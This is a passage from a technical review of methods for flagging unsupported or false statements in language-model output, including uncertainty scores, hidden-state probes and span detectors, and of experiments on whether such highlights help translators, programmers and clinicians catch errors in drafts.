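| Word-level CCP | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Savelli and colleagues, calibrated | 0.31 | 0.32 |

Both uncertainty methods were somewhat related to human judgement, but neither matched the overlap from marking the entire answer as wrong. Marking everything did well because much of the text in these short answers was false. If only 5% of the characters in a discharge summary were wrong, marking everything would get an overlap of 0.05. Overlap scores from Mu-SHROOM therefore can't be applied to clinical documents.

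Other teams used information beyond the original model's probabilities. Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, checked the answers against outside knowledge and reached an average overlap of 0.53 across languages. That average is not directly comparable with the English results, but it suggests that outside knowledge helps considerably. Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025), in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, had one language model propose false spans and three others vote on them, and came first in Arabic and Basque. Rykov, Olisov and colleagues (2025), in *SmurfCat at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, combined an uncertainty score with a model trained to find false spans.

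### Errors made with high certainty

Better weighting and better spans cannot catch an error if the model gave the wrong words high probability. The frequency of these errors depends on the model and on how certainty is defined. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for them using short factual questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, which ruled out missing knowledge as the cause. They then put the same questions in slightly different, ordinary-looking prompts and collected the wrong answers.

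The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers still counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

When the researchers changed the prompt, the confident errors recurred much more consistently than random samples of errors did, so they were not just noise around the threshold. For Llama-3.1-8B, with token probability as the score, the overlap between prompts was 26% for confident errors and 5% for random samples.

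Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make the problem worse. About 20% of errors had a certainty of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral-7B, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. This matters because hospitals and drug companies mostly use instruction-tuned models. But Simhi and colleagues induced the errors deliberately and tested short answers from models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, so their percentages don't estimate how many errors in a discharge summary would be confident.

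Comparing several samples also misses many errors. Semantic entropy is zero when every sample has the same meaning. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), this happened with many wrong outputs, from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries.

Token probabilities partly distinguished wrong outputs from right ones even when all the samples agreed. Among these outputs, wrong ones typically had higher token uncertainty than right ones on six of seven data sets. But the scores still overlapped a lot. Depending on the data set, 21% to 56% of the wrong outputs had lower token uncertainty than the typical right output, compared with about 50% for a score unrelated to correctness.

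Long clinical text may be harder still, since token entropy has performed close to chance on discharge summaries. One remaining option is to examine the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (2026) reports that some of Qwen 2.5-7B's wrong answers to trivia questions had low entropy throughout, but that some of those answers stood out in the hidden states.

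## Detectors trained on the model's internal states

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For every token, each layer computes a hidden state, which is a list of several thousand numbers. The final layer's hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token. The layers also compute attention weights, which set how much each token draws on each earlier one. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in the hidden states or attention weights that tend to accompany errors.

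A model can assign a token a high probability for different reasons. For example, "Take aspirin daily" may be predictable in a discharge summary because the record mentions aspirin, or because summaries for heart patients often contain the phrase. The output probabilities could be identical, but the model may have put much of its attention on the record in the first case and on its own previous sentence in the second, and a probe can use that difference.

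Hidden states also contain more information about reliability than token entropy does. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on single layers of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers. The probes' AUROC for finding unreliable statements peaked at 0.90 in layers 20 to 26 and was still 0.87 to 0.88 in the last five layers. Token entropy reached 0.60 on the same model.

The simplest probe is a logistic regression:

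P(error) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If h were (2, −1), w were (1.5, 0.5) and b were −1, then w·h + b would be 1.5 and the estimated probability of an error would be 0.82. Training adjusts w and b so that known errors get high probabilities and correct text gets low ones. The language model stays frozen, so training the probe does not change the text it writes.

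Unlike entropy, a probe needs labelled examples. Medical experts can compare a text with its source and mark what the source doesn't support, but this is slow. A stronger language model can do this cheaply, but the probe will also learn that model's mistakes. Researchers can also generate several outputs and treat disagreement among them as a sign of error, but a probe trained to predict disagreement detects errors only as well as disagreement does.

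### Reading a summary with and without its source

*Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) trains a detector for discharge summaries on expert labels. The detector compares a finished summary with the "brief hospital course", a note in which doctors describe the patient's admission and treatment.

A program feeds the record and then the summary into a frozen open model. At each position in the summary, the program notes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. It then supplies that token, whatever the model would have written, and moves on. This technique, known as teacher forcing, lets a model score text that it did not write. The program then repeats the process without the record and compares the two probabilities of each token:

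D = log₂ p(token | record, summary so far) − log₂ p(token | summary so far)

A positive difference means the record made the token more likely. Suppose a record mentions artificial tears but no heart medicines, and the summary tells the patient to use artificial tears and continue taking metoprolol. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Token | Probability with the record | Probability without it | D |
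|---|---|---|---|
| artificial (supported) | 0.40 | 0.01 | +5.3 bits |
| metoprolol (unsupported) | 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.4 bits |
| the | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The record makes "artificial" 40 times as likely and "metoprolol" slightly less likely. But a score near zero isn't enough to show that a word is wrong, since "the" also scores about zero and is fine. A high score can also mislead. If the record said that doctors had stopped the metoprolol, the drug's name would become more likely, even in an instruction to continue it, which would contradict the record.

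Xiao and colleagues therefore use the smaller models to compute up to 454 features for each token. These include the change in entropy between the two passes, the share of attention given to the record, the change in the hidden state from layer to layer, and the average probability of the neighbouring tokens. A classifier made of many small decision trees turns the features into a score from 0 to 1.

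The most useful single feature was a relative of D. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, z. The energy at a position is

E = −ln Σ exp(z)

Converting logits to probabilities removes their overall level. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same three probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10, but the energies are −2.4 and −12.4. The change in energy between the two passes was the most important feature in both kinds of tree classifier tested. The average probability of the five tokens on either side came second, probably because an unsupported statement usually covers several tokens. The energy change accounted for only 3% to 5% of the total importance, so the signal is spread over many features.

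### Results on discharge summaries

The researchers used 100 summaries written by doctors and 100 written by a language model, all based on records from one hospital. Two medical experts had marked every span the record did not support. These spans made up 7.33% of the tokens in the doctors' summaries and 2.05% in the model's. The higher rate for doctors does not necessarily mean they made more mistakes, because a doctor who knows the patient can add true details that are missing from the record.

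The table compares the AUPRC of Reverse Probing with that of the best of eight other scores on each model. Random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.07 on the doctors' summaries and 0.02 on the generated ones.

| Open model | Doctor-written: best rival | Doctor-written: Reverse Probing | Generated: best rival | Generated: Reverse Probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
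| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Plain token entropy had AUROCs of 0.43 to 0.54 across the two sets of summaries and two biomedical models, so it gave almost no information about which tokens lacked support.

The AUPRCs are lower on generated text largely because errors are rare. On the same two biomedical models, Reverse Probing had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.89 for the doctors' summaries and 0.88 and 0.94 for the generated ones. But a reviewer would still see many false alarms. With BioMistral-7B, one of those models, the F1 on generated summaries was 0.31, which might mean, for example, that the detector catches 41% of the unsupported tokens and only a quarter of its flags are correct.

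The comparison favors Reverse Probing, because it was the only method trained on the experts' labels. Of the eight other methods, seven involved no training and one was trained to predict semantic entropy. The researchers also had to adapt methods designed for other tasks. For semantic entropy, they had the model explain each sentence of the summary ten times and measured how much the explanations differed, which doesn't directly test whether the record supports the sentence. The results show that expert labels help a great deal, but not that these 454 features are the best way to use them. A language model trained on the same labels to compare the summary with the record would have been a stronger baseline.

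The test sets were also small. The researchers trained on 80% of the cases and held out 20%, or about 20 summaries of each kind. At the average rates, the held-out summaries would contain around 57 unsupported spans in the doctors' set and 23 in the generated set. The paper mentions five-fold cross-validation but gives no confidence intervals. Small gaps between models, such as Mistral-7B's lead over its biomedical version, could easily be due to chance.

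The weaker results with 70-billion-parameter models are harder to dismiss, since both large models did worse than all four small ones on both sets. Xiao and colleagues suggest that large models are more confident everywhere, which makes unsupported words stand out less, and that the features sample their layers too sparsely. But the fullest feature set reads hidden states from every layer and samples only the attention weights sparsely. The detectors may also overfit, because the large models supply 886 features per token from the same few training summaries. Whatever the reason, a hospital should not assume that a bigger model will make a better detector.

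Reverse Probing took about 17 minutes to process 100 summaries on a single NVIDIA B200 chip, including two minutes to train and test the classifier. Token entropy took five minutes, while the methods based on repeated sampling took seven to eight hours. Reverse Probing's rate of about ten seconds per summary is fast enough to run it before a clinician opens the draft.

### Finding and scoring spans in one pass

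Reverse Probing scores individual tokens, so the reviewer has to work out which statement is in doubt. SpanUQ, built by Zhang and colleagues at Amazon and Northeastern University, also marks the statements. In their example, "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", the detector should treat "Polish physicist", "the Nobel Prize" and "1901" as separate spans and give only the year a high uncertainty score, because she won the physics prize in 1903.

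The language model writes its answer as usual, and the program averages the hidden states from three of the model's middle layers. The detector has 32 slots, each able to hold one span. Every slot draws information from the answer's tokens and from the other slots, then outputs a start position, an end position, the chance that it holds a real span, and an uncertainty score from 0 to 1. Answers average about 15 spans, so the detector discards roughly half the slots. To refine the result, it then runs the slots through the same network again, with the initial scores as extra input. This adds less than 3% to the model's processing time.

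Slots can overlap, which is useful because one word may belong to two claims. A conventional tagger, which gives each token a single label, had an F1 of only 0.08 for finding spans. SpanUQ reached 0.910 (86% precision, 97% recall), while the best simple alternative, which cuts the text into 20-token windows, reached 0.65. However, the matching rule was lenient and counted a detected span if its overlap with the true span was at least 30% of the text the two covered together. A ten-word span could therefore count as finding a three-word claim inside it.

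The training labels come from repeated sampling. For each of 20,000 prompts, the language model wrote one main answer and 20 random alternatives. Claude Opus 4.6 split the main answer into claims and judged whether each alternative supported a claim, contradicted it or did not mention it. The label for a claim is

u = contradicting samples / (supporting samples + contradicting samples)

If 9 samples support a claim, 3 contradict it and 8 don't mention it, the label is 3/12, or 0.25. SpanUQ learns to predict this label from the hidden states of the main answer alone, so it needs no further sampling after training.

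Across five open models, SpanUQ's AUROC for separating labels of at least 0.5 from lower ones ranged from 0.908 to 0.944. Token entropy scored 0.57 to 0.60. SelfCheckGPT, which compares ten samples, reached 0.78 to 0.82, but the test put it at a disadvantage by giving every span in an answer the same score. A simple probe that received the true span boundaries came closest to SpanUQ, at 0.86 to 0.89.

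### Falsehoods that the model repeats

Those AUROCs measure how well SpanUQ predicts disagreement among samples, not how well it detects falsehoods. To compare disagreement with falsehood, five annotators checked 2,000 spans written by Qwen3-14B against outside sources. The last column below is the share of false spans multiplied by the number of spans.

| Label u | Spans | Share that were false | Approximate number of false spans |
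|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,562 | 5.8% | 91 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 122 | 36.1% | 44 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 66 | 47.0% | 31 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 81 | 72.8% | 59 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 169 | 87.6% | 148 |

Spans with higher labels were clearly false more often. But 8.6% of the spans with labels below 0.5 were also false, about 147 of the 373 false spans (39%). In most of these cases, the samples that addressed the claim repeated the falsehood. If a model names the wrong drug in all 20 samples, the label is 0, and training teaches the detector to treat the statement as reliable. Even a detector that reproduced the labels perfectly would miss all 147 at a threshold of 0.5.

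Zhang and colleagues suggest that hidden states may reveal doubt that does not appear in the samples. This is possible, but SpanUQ's training does not reward detecting such doubt, since it penalises a high score on any statement that the model consistently repeats.

The labels also erred in the other direction. Of the spans labeled 0.5 or higher, 22.3% were true. The researchers examined 45 of these and found that in 40 the samples really had disagreed, so the model was uncertain even though its main answer happened to be right.

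The researchers also used the annotators' judgements to grade SpanUQ itself. Of all the spans, 18.6% were false. After the researchers set aside the 20% with the highest SpanUQ scores, 10.5% of the rest were false. For every 1,000 spans, a person who read the 200 with the highest scores would therefore find about 102 of the 186 false ones, or 55%. A person who instead read the 200 with the highest token entropy would find about 35%.

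A further weakness for clinical text is that the label ignores samples that don't mention a claim. If an invented symptom appeared in one summary and the other 20 omitted it, the claim would have no label, and the researchers dropped such claims from the data. If one of the 20 repeated the symptom and the rest omitted it, the claim's label would be 0, the same as for a fact that all 20 confirmed. The benchmark consisted of general questions and biographies in English, so its results do not show how well SpanUQ would find unsupported statements in a summary or translation.

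### Probes that learn from another model's judgements

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, kept labelling costs down to about $100 per model by using GPT-4o. A smaller model answered 3,300 prompts for biographies, and GPT-4o split the answers into claims and judged each one. In a check against human labels, GPT-4o was right on 97% of English claims but only 83% of German ones.

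Uncertainty heads are detectors that take as input the attention each token pays to the few tokens before it, along with the highest token probabilities. Attention alone gave an AUPRC of 0.62 on validation data, compared with 0.58 for hidden states alone. Their developers believe that hidden states contain so much information about the topic that a detector soon starts memorising its training examples.

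On new biographies by Mistral-7B, the head had an AUPRC of 0.66, compared with 0.50 for claim-conditioned probability (CCP) and 0.29 for guessing. It also worked on some topics outside its training, such as films, where its AUPRC was 0.47, compared with 0.27 for CCP. A head trained on English biographies by another model, Gemma 2, reached 0.56 on Chinese ones, compared with 0.44 for the best method that needed no training. But on medical questions from the MedQUAD collection, it scored 0.555, no better than four untrained methods, which scored between 0.549 and 0.561.

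*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) applies the Mahalanobis distance, which other researchers had used to spot unusual input documents, to output tokens. For each layer, the method fits a distribution to the hidden states of tokens from outputs that had already passed a quality check. It then measures how far each token in a new output is from the centre of each layer's distribution and averages these distances over the output. A linear regression combines the layer averages, and the best versions also use sequence probability.

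The quality check is essential because a cloud fitted to a mixture of good and bad outputs makes bad ones look normal. Leaving it out lowered the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) by 0.2 to 0.3 on two collections. Measuring distances token by token also worked much better than averaging the embeddings first, which usually gave PRRs near or below zero. For single claims, the distances did worse than CCP (AUROC 0.65 versus 0.72), but combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.75.

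The most direct medical test comes from radiology. *ReXTrust* (Hardy, Kim and Rajpurkar, 2024) trained a detector on the hidden states of MedVersa, a model that writes reports from chest X-rays. The detector scores one finding at a time, such as "There is pneumonia". GPT-4o labeled each finding by comparing it with the radiologist's report, and any finding that the report did not fully support counted as an error. A true finding that the radiologist had left out would therefore count as an error too.

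The researchers trained ReXTrust on data from 231 patients and tested it on data from 58 others. Its AUROC was 0.875, compared with 0.800 for a method that compares samples, 0.736 for token entropy and 0.654 for CCP. On findings that GPT-4o labeled clinically important, ReXTrust's AUROC was 0.896. Combining it with the sampling method raised the overall AUROC only slightly, to 0.882. Token entropy did much better here than on discharge summaries, perhaps because MedVersa was scoring its own text rather than text from another source.

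The detector's performance again varied by condition, which the overall figure did not show. Even when Hardy and colleagues counted only clinically relevant findings with very high or very low scores, F1 was 0.91 for pneumonia but 0.62 for pneumothorax and 0.58 for tubes. Comparing sampled reports had also worked badly for pneumothorax in the RaDialog study. A collapsed lung or a misplaced breathing tube can be an emergency, so a radiologist would still need to check these findings even when the detector gave them a low score.

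### Wrong information in the source

The source document can itself be wrong. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested how false context affects a model's answers and its uncertainty. They took 3,000 questions with supporting passages from two public collections and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the passages to contain plausible falsehoods. Three open models then answered each question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the false one.

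Correct passages made the models more accurate and less uncertain. False passages often made them consistently wrong, even on questions they had mostly answered correctly without a passage, and their uncertainty on those questions stayed low. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B read that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US presidential election. When asked who the president was, it gave the first token of "Oliver" a logit of 45.3. It was less confident without the passage, when it answered "Joe Biden", which was correct when its training ended, and gave "Joe" a logit of 30.6.

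The researchers then trained probes to predict whether a whole answer was correct. Each probe reads the hidden states of the answer's most uncertain tokens, where a mistake may be easiest to recognise. Zhou and colleagues report that the probes consistently beat the uncertainty scores alone. However, those scores fail when the context is misleading, so beating them there is not a high standard. The probes also only detect errors, so someone still has to check the answer to correct it.

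In clinical work, low uncertainty may mean only that the model is following its source closely. If a hospital record wrongly lists metoprolol and the summary repeats it, Reverse Probing would probably give the drug a low uncertainty score, because the record makes its name more likely. Finding the error requires information from another source, such as the pharmacy's list or the patient.

### Moving a detector to a new setting

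A probe normally works with only one language model, because hidden states differ between models in length and in what each number represents. A hospital has to train a new probe if it switches models, and it should at least retest the existing one after a model update. Training SpanUQ takes three to nine hours on one graphics processor, but the labels require 20 samples for each of 20,000 prompts and nearly six million comparisons between claims and samples. Zhang and colleagues made new labels for each of their five models.

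Simpler probes may need fewer graded outputs. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that 200 to 500 worked almost as well as several thousand on most of their datasets. But those grades applied to whole outputs. Marking individual words takes longer, and errors in good drafts are so rare that a few hundred documents may contain only a few of each kind.

A probe can also lose its advantage when the type of text changes. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained their detector on every collection except the one they tested it on. The table gives PRRs with Llama-3.1-8B for the version that combines token distances with sequence probability.

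| Test material | Trained on the same material | Trained on other material | Sequence probability, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Questions about common misconceptions | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Dialogue summaries | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Science questions | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Multiple-choice exams | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.41 |

On medical questions, the detector went from clearly better than sequence probability to slightly worse. A different way of combining the two scores transferred better, but it only matched sequence probability there. But the detector kept a large lead on multiple-choice exams, even though its training included none. A team therefore can't use a published average to predict how a probe will perform on its own documents.

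There is even less evidence on whether detectors work across hospitals. The discharge summaries and chest X-rays in these studies come from the same Boston hospital, and neither study tested its detector at another one. Doctors elsewhere may use different abbreviations, templates and rules about what belongs in a summary. A new hospital would need to label some of its own documents, keep all of each patient's documents in either the training set or the test set, and compare the detector with a score that needs no training, such as sequence probability.

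Drug-safety translation would need the same groundwork. Shelmanov and colleagues note that the transfer of their heads to translation and summarisation needs further study. The experts who reviewed GSK's 210 translations recorded which kinds of error each case contained, but a word-level detector would need training data in which reviewers had marked which words were wrong.

### Using an open model to score a closed model's text

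Commercial models generally do not expose their hidden states or attention weights, so a hospital cannot attach a probe to them. As with token entropy, it can run an open model over the finished text instead. Reverse Probing already works this way, using Mistral-7B to score doctors' summaries that the model did not write. The method needs only the source and the summary, and both can stay on the hospital's own computers.

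The score is again only a proxy for the writing model's uncertainty. This is a serious problem for answers from memory, because whether one model knows a fact is weak evidence of whether another does. It matters less for summaries, because the open model is given the same record and the aim is to check whether the record supports the text.

A different model can even help catch errors that the writing model made confidently, such as a product name it learned wrongly. If the open model has learned the right name, it will give the wrong one a low probability. The error will probably go undetected if both models learned the same wrong name, perhaps from the same web pages.

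Other probes may be less accurate on text that their model did not write. SpanUQ, the uncertainty heads and ReXTrust were all trained on the internal states of models writing their own text, and another author's wording can produce different patterns. Shelmanov and colleagues tested a related case by training a head for Gemma 2 on text written by Mistral. Its AUPRC on biographies written by Gemma was 0.435, compared with 0.461 after training on Gemma's text and 0.307 for CCP, so it kept most of the improvement over CCP. They did not test whether a head can score another model's text, as a hospital would need it to, and they recommend creating new training data for each model.

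The open model must also understand the source. If it reads Japanese poorly, a Japanese safety report will barely change its predictions for the English translation. The difference would then be near zero for both correct and invented drug names, and the detector would have little basis for telling them apart.

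## Whether highlights help reviewers

A highlight can fall on an error without helping the reviewer correct it. The reviewer may ignore the highlight, misjudge the problem or have spotted the error anyway. Precision, recall and AUROC measure only whether highlights fall on errors. To find out whether highlights help reviewers correct more errors or finish sooner, researchers have to run an experiment in which some reviewers work without them.

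### An experiment with professional translators

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) ran a test close to drug-safety work in *QE4PE*, a study of post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft. The 42 professional translators worked from English, half into Italian and half into Dutch. An open translation model, NLLB 3.3B, produced the drafts from social media posts and biomedical research abstracts.

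In each language, three translators corrected the drafts in advance, twelve did the main experiment and six graded the results. The researchers split the twelve into four groups of three, each with a fast, an average and a slow editor. Every group edited the same 51 documents, about 6,800 English words, under one of four conditions:

- The first group saw no highlights.
- The second saw human-made highlights on text that at least two of the three earlier translators had changed, with a stronger mark where all three had.
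- The third saw highlights from XCOMET-XXL, a model that had learned from translation errors marked by people. Sarti and colleagues call these supervised highlights.
- The fourth saw uncertainty highlights based on NLLB's own probabilities. A program scored each draft ten times with random parts of the network switched off, and marked words whose log-probability varied widely between runs.

In a preliminary comparison with human edits, the uncertainty method, which is more elaborate than surprisal, had an AUPRC of 0.23 for Italian and 0.31 for Dutch. XCOMET-XXL scored about the same, and plain log-probability scored 0.09 in both languages.

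The editing software recorded every keystroke. Sarti and colleagues measured speed as the amount of source text a translator processed per unit of time, excluding pauses of more than five minutes. After the main task, all the translators edited a few more documents without highlights, which gave a baseline for each person. The graders marked minor and major errors in the original draft and every edited version of 148 passages, and scored each version from 0 to 100. The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors in the drafts, such as a wrong number or a missing "no".

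### Where the highlights fell

A highlight can itself prompt an edit, so counting how often translators changed highlighted text would overstate the highlights' accuracy. Sarti and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the same text the translators without highlights changed. The table gives this share.

| Text that the highlighter marked | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 6% | 16% |
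| Uncertainty highlights | 11% | 22% |
| Supervised highlights | 14% | 28% |
| Human-made highlights | 18% | 28% |

All three kinds of highlight were more likely than random marks to fall on text that needed editing. The percentages are based on characters, so when a translator corrected only a word's ending, the rest of the highlighted word counted as unedited. This makes the highlights look less precise than they were.

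Uncertainty highlights affected editing differently in the two languages. Italian translators who saw the highlights changed 25% of the marked text, compared with 11% among those who did not see them. In Dutch the figures were 20% and 22%. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may contribute. But only three translators in each language worked without highlights, so the same contrast could have arisen if the three Italians were unusually reluctant to make changes.

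### Speed and remaining errors

No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Editing time depended far more on the translator and the passage. A statistical model that included both explained 93% of the variation in editing time, compared with 41% without them. Editing took longer when more of the text was highlighted. According to the paper's text, highlights sped up the Italian translators, but the coefficients in its regression table indicate longer editing times.

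Highlights hindered translators more on biomedical text than on social media posts. Two-thirds of the translators who had highlights were up to twice as slow on biomedical abstracts as when they later worked without them. On social media posts, the same proportion were up to three times as fast. Sarti and colleagues think that biomedical highlights led to slow terminology checks, while many problems in the social media posts were style problems that could be fixed quickly. A drug-safety reviewer would mostly face slow terminology checks.

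The table shows the average number of major errors left in the graded passages, and the share of planted errors that translators edited.

| Version | Major errors, Italian | Major errors, Dutch | Planted errors edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine draft | 55 | 39 | – |
| Edited without highlights | 19 | 24 | 44% |
| Edited with uncertainty highlights | 42 | 18 | 60% |
| Edited with supervised highlights | 28 | 30 | 60% |
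| Edited with human-made highlights | 6 | 32 | 63% |

Human-made highlights gave the best result in Italian and the worst in Dutch, while uncertainty highlights did the reverse. Italian translators with uncertainty highlights edited more than twice as much text as those without highlights, yet left more than twice as many major errors. Each figure comes from three translators, so these counts can't establish which kind of highlight is best. The scores from 0 to 100 also differed little between conditions.

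The results were more encouraging for planted errors, which translators edited more often with every kind of highlight than with none. Human-made highlights helped only slightly more than the other kinds with these errors, so a more accurate highlighter might not help reviewers much more.

The uncertainty highlights marked all 13 planted errors, but translators still left 40% of them unchanged. One planted error turned "no significant differences" between patients' diagnoses into "significant differences". It was highlighted in both languages, but four of the six translators did not correct it. The highlights are also unlikely to catch all of the model's own confident mistakes, because researchers wrote the planted errors and NLLB was therefore scoring words it had not chosen.

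Most translators did not believe the highlights had helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the results on planted errors suggest the highlights did help. Several found the highlights distracting. Only one translator with human-made highlights said they made editing faster and easier.

### Highlighting what people are likely to change

A word often gets a low probability because other wordings would work as well, so a highlighter might do better by predicting which words a person would change. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer had up to ten minutes to correct each of three pieces of faulty code that OpenAI's Codex model had written.

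One task had no highlights. In another, the software highlighted every token with a probability below 0.694. In the third, it highlighted tokens that at least four of six other programmers had changed when correcting the same code, a method Vasconcelos and colleagues call an edit model. They set the two thresholds so that each method highlighted about 200 characters across the three tasks.

| Measure | No highlights | Low probability | Edit model |
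|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting by probability gave no benefit over plain code. It often marked the start of a function or the name of a new variable, where several choices would have been fine. Programmers finished significantly faster with the edit model than with probability highlights, but the differences in tests passed could have been due to chance. The time limit probably hid part of the speed gain, because 44% of programmers ran out of time with the edit model, compared with 70% in each of the other two conditions.

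The edit model also had an unrealistic advantage, much like the human-made highlights in the translation experiment, because it was trained on people's corrections of the same code it marked. A drug company could train a general version on its reviewers' past corrections of other documents, but that version would be less accurate and would learn to ignore any kind of error that reviewers habitually miss.

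### Coloured words and medical answers

Highlights can make people trust a text more. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and the fourth saw words shaded red according to their token probabilities. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

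Participants agreed with the model 73.0% of the time when they saw shaded words and 67.4% when they saw no uncertainty information. They agreed more often both when the model was right and when it was wrong, so their accuracy didn't improve (64.8% with shading, 65.7% without). This may be because a wrong answer with little red shading looked as though it had passed a check.

The diagram did not raise agreement, but people who saw it opened a link on only 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and also searched the web less. The diagram was meant to encourage checking, but people partly relied on it instead of checking. Its scores came from the model's own stated confidence, so they were a poor substitute for an outside source.

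These participants had to accept or reject an answer on a subject they did not know. A safety specialist checking a translation against the Japanese report has the expertise and the evidence to judge a marked word, so the higher agreement may not carry over. It is still a reason to measure reviewers' accuracy and not just whether they like the shading.

### A ranked list of things to check

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced loose highlights with a list of items to inspect. The program splits a text into possible targets, which can be a word, a sentence, a longer passage or a relationship between statements. For the first three kinds, a logistic regression uses signals recorded while the model was writing to estimate P, the probability that the text is factually supported. A target's priority is 1 − P, so a detail with an estimated 30% chance of being supported gets 0.70 and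 appears above one with a 60% chance, which gets 0.40.

The researchers trained the regression on 7,059 targets labelled by a language model with web search. For relationships, such as two dates that may conflict, the program uses the confidence of the language model that extracted them. Selecting a target opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests a way to check it.

Eighteen regular users of language models, aged 18 to 26, each reviewed two long answers about people, historical events or science. They reviewed one with U-Lens and the other with each sentence labelled as having low, medium or high support. They could check only five items per answer before passing it on to an imagined teammate.

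| Measure | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on text without an error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements about the checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the final note, from 0 to 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 |

U-Lens clearly helped people choose what to check. Nearly every item they chose contained a real error. However, they still reached the wrong conclusion about more than a quarter of those items, and the improvement in their judgements was not statistically significant.

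U-Lens also differed from the sentence labels in that it marked smaller pieces of text and included a ranking, explanations and suggested actions, so the experiment cannot show which of these saved time. The experiment had no group without cues. Mei and colleagues did not report how many errors participants missed elsewhere in the text, which is the figure a safety reviewer would need most.

### How well clinicians review drafts without highlights

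Studies of clinicians editing drafts without highlights give an idea of how much highlights could add. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), 17 physicians at a Japanese eye department wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients. Eight edited drafts from a language model and nine started from templates. Editing a draft took about 59 seconds less than starting from a template for discharge summaries, but 53 seconds more for referral letters. Neither difference was statistically significant.

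Blinded specialists rated the edited drafts above the physicians' own documents on most measures of quality, and rated unedited drafts lowest. Physicians were therefore improving the drafts without highlights. Writing a referral from a template took under three minutes, so having even a few extra highlights to check could make using a draft slower than writing from the template.

Physicians also catch some invented content unaided. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 drafts that found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who edited that draft, all but the least experienced removed it. A highlight could have helped that physician, but one error is far too few to estimate how often highlights would help.

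Review was less effective in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. Editors had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to correct the summary. Senior physicians judged that the edited machine summaries still contained more invented content than summaries written by physicians, although the inventions were not usually severe. Highlights can help more when time is this short, but hurried reviewers may also be the most tempted to read only the highlighted text.

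### Errors outside the highlights

The main worry about highlighting is that reviewers will neglect unmarked text. Suppose a batch of translations contains 100 errors and a reviewer working without highlights corrects half of them. A highlighter with 60% recall marks 60 of the errors, and the reviewer corrects 70% of those, or 42. Whether highlighting increases the total number of corrections depends on how many of the other 40 errors the reviewer corrects.

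| Share of unmarked errors corrected | Marked errors corrected | Unmarked errors corrected | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42 | 20 | 62 | +12 |
| 40% | 42 | 16 | 58 | +8 |
| 20% | 42 | 8 | 50 | 0 |
| 10% | 42 | 4 | 46 | −4 |

Highlights increase the number of corrections only if

recall × gain on marked errors > (1 − recall) × loss on unmarked errors

Highlights help overall at 60% recall if the loss in percentage points is less than one and a half times the gain, but at 20% recall the gain has to be more than four times the loss. The gain is also smaller if the highlights mark obvious errors. If the reviewer would have corrected 65% of the marked errors anyway, the highlights add only 5 points, and at 60% recall a loss of more than 7.5 points on the unmarked errors would cancel the benefit. This count also weights all errors equally, although one missed overdose could matter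 more than several corrected dates.

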